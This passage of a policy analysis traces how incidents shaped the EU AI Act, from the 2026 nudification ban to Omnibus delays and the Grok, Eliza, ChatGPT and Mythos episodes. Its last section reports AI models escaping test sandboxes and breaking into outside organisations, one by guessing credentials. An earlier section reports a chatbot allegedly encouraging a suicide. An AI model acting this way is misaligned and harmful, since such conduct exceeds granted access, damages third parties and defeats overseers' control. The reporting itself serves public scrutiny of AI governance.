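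The softer safeguards standard matters more. The presidency added the words "reasonable" and "proportionate", and left negotiators to choose between "effective" and "adequate". They settled on "reasonable and adequate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make a million attempts to undress someone and a company's filter stops 999 of every 1,000. A thousand images still get through. Under the March mandate, a regulator could argue that the filter did not reliably prevent the images and was therefore not effective. The final wording still includes "reliably prevent", but it gives the company a stronger defense if no competitor has a better filter.

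The compromise also contained a bracketed exemption, which negotiators later removed, for users whose conduct already fell under EU criminal law directives. Oddly, the AI Act's ban on use would not have applied to people whose conduct was bad enough to be a crime.

### What the law now prohibits

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), was signed on 8 July and adds two points to Article 5, the list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that, without consent, shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive.

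A provider breaks the ban by selling or launching a system intended for this purpose, or a general system that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and letting people report abuse. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or learn about, as far as is reasonable given how they distribute the system. That condition helps developers of open-source models, who cannot easily fix copies already downloaded.

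Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary pictures does not break the ban, even if it produces a nude image by accident. Most of the people who prompted Grok, like the boys in Almendralejo, would not count as deployers. The ban targets the company behind the system, and punishing users remains a matter for criminal law.

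The drafters also addressed some borderline cases. A clothing shop's virtual try-on tool is legal if it shows no intimate parts or if the customer explicitly consents. In an emergency, doctors may use realistic simulations of a patient who cannot consent. Brightening an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulation, because it doesn't expose anything new. A recital on abuse material permits testers to check whether a system can produce such material, where national law provides a defence. Without that defence, a company could hardly check that its own safeguards worked. In April, the equivalent recital gave only police and court work as examples.

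The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. The same amending law gives the Commission powers to supervise AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, so it can enforce the ban directly against an assistant like Grok. The Commission had asked for those powers in November 2025, so they were not a response to the images.

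### Criticism of the wording

Koever reports that Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance objected to the word "identifiable" because it could create loopholes in enforcement. A company might argue, for example, that a person with a blurred face is not identifiable, even if friends would recognise the tattoo or the room. The law's recitals partly answer this objection. They justify the ban's interference with free expression partly by noting that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. Without that limit, the ban could have covered any artificial nude, and a court might have found it disproportionate.

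The definition of intimate parts leaves a wider gap. A recital lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these and no sexually explicit activity. So a system that puts a stranger in a bikini would usually remain legal under this ban, even if the result is humiliating. In April, the list required "fully exposed" buttocks and, for breasts, named only the female nipple and areola. Negotiators later extended it slightly.

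The recitals also address Slovenia's worry about duplication. They say that the same conduct may also break criminal law, and require governments to respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same act. Another recital says the ban will give companies clarity and so help with "implementation challenges"; addressing these is the bill's official purpose. This seems to be a reply to the doubts about whether a new prohibition belonged in a simplification law.

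The safeguards standard is still vague. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as measures that providers could use, but neither the articles nor the recitals set a minimum success rate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before the final version is available.

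### Older demands

Łabuz had already called for a direct ban on sexual deepfakes in October 2023, and the 2024 directive on violence against women required governments to punish people who spread them, if this was likely to cause serious harm. That directive also uses the terms "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so the drafters of the 2026 ban had existing terms to draw on, as they did for child abuse material from the 2011 directive. Both directives deal with what people do with the images, and the AI Act's ban adds a duty on the companies that supply the tools.

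No government had previously been prepared to insist on a ban. Spain held the Council presidency when the Almendralejo pictures came to light in September 2023, but its drafts of the AI Act that autumn contained no ban on nudification apps, even though the harm was similar to that of the Grok images, the victims were Spanish, and the trilogues were still open. In 2026, Spain called the same kind of ban a red line. The scale of the Grok images and the prominence of X most likely explain the difference, although Spain also had a domestic motive by then, as its parliament was considering a government bill on protecting minors online that would punish sexual deepfakes.

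Campaigners may have helped make the ban on abuse material possible, but neither Spain nor France cited a campaign in its comments. The two governments were also not a lasting coalition in Sabatier's sense, since they agreed on nudification but disagreed on registration in the same bill. France wanted to return to the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. Spain wanted to keep a simplified register, and it was kept.

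### Delay and machinery

Most of the Digital Omnibus was not a response to any incident. Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission wanted the rules to start once standards and guidance were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council both preferred certainty, so they made those deadlines the fixed start dates. This gave companies that had complained about the timetable the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

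The dispute over products was much harder to settle. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, most of those rules apply only once lawmakers write them into the product's own law. Finland's comments in February mention that Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, had proposed moving all of Section A into Section B. In March, the Parliament adopted that change, arguing that overlapping rules raised costs without improving protection.

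The Council presidency reported that no government supported such a radical change, which would have exempted those sectors from most high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. It offered a package of smaller concessions and asked the ambassadors how much further they would go. Option A was to offer nothing more. Option D, the most generous, was to narrow the definition of the relevant risks and move some product laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation", into Section B.

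The 28 April trilogue in Strasbourg failed over Annex I, as Mondaq and Koever both report. Negotiators agreed on essentially option D early on 7 May. Only machinery moved, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The Parliament also secured much of its list of functions that do not make an AI component safety-related, including user assistance, performance optimisation and convenience.

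Germany had also asked in February that companies count as complying with the AI Act where a product law already covered the same point. Spain agreed on condition that the product law was equally detailed. The final law comes close to this request by letting the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements where a product law protects people at least as well. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the special treatment of machinery as a loss of consumer protection. Koever describes the Commission's new power as a back door for further deregulation.

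These changes fit a bargaining explanation well. An industry association had a proposal ready, the Parliament adopted it, the governments resisted, and the result lay between the two positions. The ban developed differently. Its wording was not settled until May, but both institutions had accepted the principle by March, and no one with influence defended nudification apps.

### Did the ban help the package to pass?

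The ban gave politicians something popular to announce alongside a long list of concessions to industry. Spain's press release about the 7 May deal opens with sexual deepfakes and only later covers the product rules, on which Spain had opposed the Parliament. The Parliament put the ban in the headline of its announcement. Members who disliked the delays could cite the ban as a reason to vote for the law, or at least not to vote against it.

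The vote suggests that the law would have passed without the ban. The European Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Even if everyone who abstained had voted against it, it would have passed by 423 to 231. Defeating it would have also required 96 supporters to change sides, so the ban was decisive only if it won over a very large number of members. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the law firm Cooley.

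The August deadline for the high-risk rules was a stronger reason to agree. Belgium and Finland feared in February that the ban would take up some of the little time left, but the talks broke down over lifts, toys and machinery instead. The ban probably made the law easier to defend in public but did little to get it passed.

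## Other prominent AI events, from Italy's ChatGPT ban to Claude Mythos

The Grok images changed the AI Act within months, but other prominent events did not. Four of them drew wide attention while lawmakers could still change the text: the death of a Belgian man after long exchanges with a chatbot, Italy's block of ChatGPT, the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, and the alarm over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The comparison for each event covers only the main provisions of the next drafts, so a recital may still refer to it in passing.

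### A death in Belgium

In late March 2023, a widow told the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* about the weeks before her husband's suicide. He was a father of two in his thirties who had become deeply anxious about climate change and confided in a chatbot called Eliza. An American start-up had built Eliza on GPT-J, an open-source alternative to GPT-3, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. The widow was convinced that her husband would still be alive without the chatbot.

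Accounts differ on what the chatbot did. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reports that it did not try to dissuade the man from suicide. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) says it reportedly encouraged him.

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, immediately linked the case to the AI Act. After speaking with the family, he announced a working group to analyse the draft and propose "essential adaptations". He wanted to use the Act to raise the risk level of certain AI applications.

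The Parliament's next text did not do that. Its high-risk list had no entry for companion chatbots and no longer had one for AI-written text. Article 28b required developers of foundation models to reduce risks to health, but two weeks before the story appeared, the rapporteurs had already proposed that developers document risks. Unlike the February draft, the article covered free open-source models like GPT-J. That change could be a response to the case, but nobody is on record as linking the two.

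The Council widened the ban on manipulative systems four months before the man's death became public, so news of the death could not have prompted that change, although the ban looks like a closer match to his case. The 2021 proposal required an intention to distort a person's behaviour. The Council's general approach also covered systems that have that effect, and under the final Act the effect is enough.

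Companion chatbots are still not on the high-risk list, but they are being discussed again, partly because of later deaths. One was that of a 14-year-old American whose mother sued Character.AI. Fraser, a law scholar, discusses this case alongside the Belgian one. In November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, considered AI companions as a possible topic for future work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

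### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing personal data through ChatGPT in Italy. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the three main grounds were that OpenAI did not check users' ages, told people too little about what it did with their data, and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the chatbot.

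OpenAI blocked access in Italy and offered to cooperate. The Garante published its conditions on 12 April and suspended the order in return for OpenAI's promise to meet them by the end of the month, according to Bocconi University. The block lasted almost a month. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI clarified how it used personal data.

Italian politicians disagreed about the block. Benifei, the Parliament's Italian co-rapporteur, told the Daily Dot that the GDPR was "not too dated" to deal with AI, and that the AI Act would keep it as the rule with very few exceptions. Italy's deputy prime minister called the order "excessive". A group of Italian researchers and entrepreneurs petitioned for ChatGPT's return and for updated AI rules. Reuters' *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (2023) reported that regulators elsewhere were concluding that the GDPR could apply to generative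 AI companies.

Two drafts of the Act followed soon after Italy's order against ChatGPT, the revised text of 20 April and the committees' text of 11 May. Their duties for foundation models did not include age checks or specify when a developer may train on personal data. The duty to examine datasets for bias came from the rapporteurs' proposals of 14 March, before the order.

The Garante's order may have influenced two provisions, but both links are weak. The Garante had complained about a lack of information on training, and the rapporteurs proposed their copyright-disclosure duty less than three weeks later, but copyright was not one of the Garante's grounds. The late-April requirement to design generative models in accordance with EU law would also have covered the GDPR, but the negotiators singled out freedom of expression, while the Garante's order was about privacy.

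### The dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The Associated Press called it a "sudden and mostly unexplained exit" in *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023). He was back in charge within a week.

The dismissal came at an ideal moment to influence the Act, in the middle of the dispute over self-regulation for foundation models and less than three weeks before the final trilogue. In remarks reported by Reuters and carried by Fortune (2023), Benifei said the affair showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". He called for sound, transparent and enforceable regulation, especially for the most powerful models. Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate* describes a "renewed sense of urgency" in the talks.

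The next draft, eleven days after the dismissal, made developers' duties lighter. The text of 6 December was stricter, but its changes have no particular connection with a boardroom dispute. The main duties in both drafts and the final Act concern what developers must document, test, secure and report, not who controls the company.

Altman's dismissal might instead have helped the Parliament keep the duties binding. This is hard to rule out, but Benifei and his colleagues didn't need persuading. They had walked out of a meeting over the same question a week before the dismissal, and IAPP reported Tudorache calling foundation models the "most difficult" issue two days before it.

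### Claude Mythos and the amending law

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from release because it feared the model could exploit software vulnerabilities. According to an article by Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure. It was also the first to complete, without human help, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

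The Parliament's internal market committee, which was working on amendments to the AI Act, responded to the alarm by inviting Anthropic to a hearing with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, and Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The draft agenda covered the safety and cybersecurity risks of advanced AI and how they relate to EU regulation. Anthropic also briefed the Commission on the model's cyber capabilities.

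These contacts were about information and oversight. Farrell thought the Act already covered the problem, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with offensive cyber capabilities throughout a model's life. He recommended more technical expertise and greater use of outside evaluations and the scientific panel.

The amending law's main changes do not deal with such models, and the April trilogue broke down over industrial products. *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* (Kiorri, 2026) describes an argument between supporters who wanted less red tape and critics who saw a concession to large technology companies. The most relevant change gave the AI Office wider powers, but the Commission had asked for them in November 2025.

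### Why these events had so little effect

Several explanations could account for the difference between these events and the Grok images. The table shows how well each one fits.

| Explanation | Belgian death | Italy's block | OpenAI dismissal | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft provision to attach a change to | No | No | No | Partly |
| Another law or authority already in charge | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
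| Wrong stage of the procedure | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| No organised sponsor for a specific clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both sides could cite the event | No | Yes | Possibly | No |

The lack of a suitable provision to amend does little to explain why these events left the text unchanged. In spring 2023, the Parliament was rewriting the high-risk list and drafting duties for foundation models, so it could easily have added a line on companion chatbots or age checks. In November 2023, the disputed articles were the ones Benifei wanted to strengthen. Of these events, only the Mythos alarm came during talks on a bill mostly about other things, and the Grok images led to a ban under the same conditions.

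The stage of the procedure mainly determines who can act. Michel belonged to a national government, and the governments had fixed their position in December 2022. Belgium took over the Council presidency only in January 2024, after negotiators had settled the text. But Belgian members of the Parliament could have proposed the idea in committee. Spain raised its ban in January 2026. By late March, both institutions had adopted their mandates, the Parliament by 569 votes to 45, so a new rule on cyber capabilities would have required them to open another subject with the August deadline approaching.

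Politicians seem to want a new rule when an existing one has visibly failed. Italy's ChatGPT block gave lawmakers no reason to fix anything because another law already applied and it worked. The Garante brought OpenAI into talks within days and lifted the block on its own conditions within a month. By contrast, regulators struggled to enforce their fines against Clearview, and lawmakers added a ban. In the case of the Grok images, France argued specifically that existing laws could not keep such a tool off the market.

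An event that both sides can cite should also have less effect. Benifei could cite Italy's block as proof that European law was fit for AI, while critics could cite it as proof that regulators drive useful products away. The OpenAI dismissal can also be read two ways. A government that wanted to protect Mistral could have argued that Europe should not depend on one unstable American company, but there is no record of France, Germany or Italy doing so.

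The lack of a sponsor fits all four events, if a sponsor is someone with a specific clause and the power to insist on it. Michel had a working group but is not known to have proposed any wording. Benifei had power, but he asked for binding rules that he already supported. Nobody proposed a clause about the governance of AI companies. By contrast, Spain in 2026 had both a text and a red line. The same explanation fits the Almendralejo case of 2023, after which Spain did not insist on a ban.

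This explanation has a weakness, though. A sponsor may come forward because an event is shocking enough or because a remedy is easy to write. Banning an app that undresses people, for example, is a much simpler request than making a chatbot respond well to someone in despair. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of having a sponsor from the effects of shock and an easy remedy.

### The break-ins disclosed from July 2026

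AI models broke into real organisations during security tests in 2026, but the incidents became public too late to affect the amending law, which the Council had approved on 29 June. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of its test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

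An earlier incident happened in May, while the law was still open to amendment. OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required. Lawmakers could not respond to an incident they did not know about, which is why Birkland's definition depends on disclosure as well as harm.

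The break-ins exposed a possible gap in the Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. The Commission says the Act's systemic-risk duties still apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and many of its powers depend on a product being on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

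So far, the Commission has responded with enforcement. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By late November it was also asking how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

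Proposals for new law have come mostly from members of the Parliament, and most concern liability, meaning who pays when AI causes harm. In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens asked for the return of the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025. Benifei argues that the AI Act's fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. This demand predates the break-ins. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* describes a letter from the two members soon after the withdrawal. The demand is now broader in scope. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

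Other proposals would also go beyond the present Act:

- Voss suggested an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, reports of incidents and liability rules. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, describes the plan.
- Scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports.
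- In a statement of 16 November, the Commission's science and ethics advisers asked it to enforce the Act and ensure that regulation evolves with the technology, without naming an article to change in their summary (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*).

That month, three organisations (including Farrell's), two members of the Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They cited both Mythos and the break-ins, but asked for full enforcement of the existing rules and more capacity to verify what companies report.

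The demand for liability rules has sponsors and an older text to build on, and the break-ins exposed a gap in the existing rules, but no bill is open. Only the Commission can propose one, and Virkkunen says the current Act is enough. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the October debate, blamed the directive's failure on "big reluctance" among national governments. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead the Parliament's work on the amending law, told the Socialists and Greens that they were living on a different planet.
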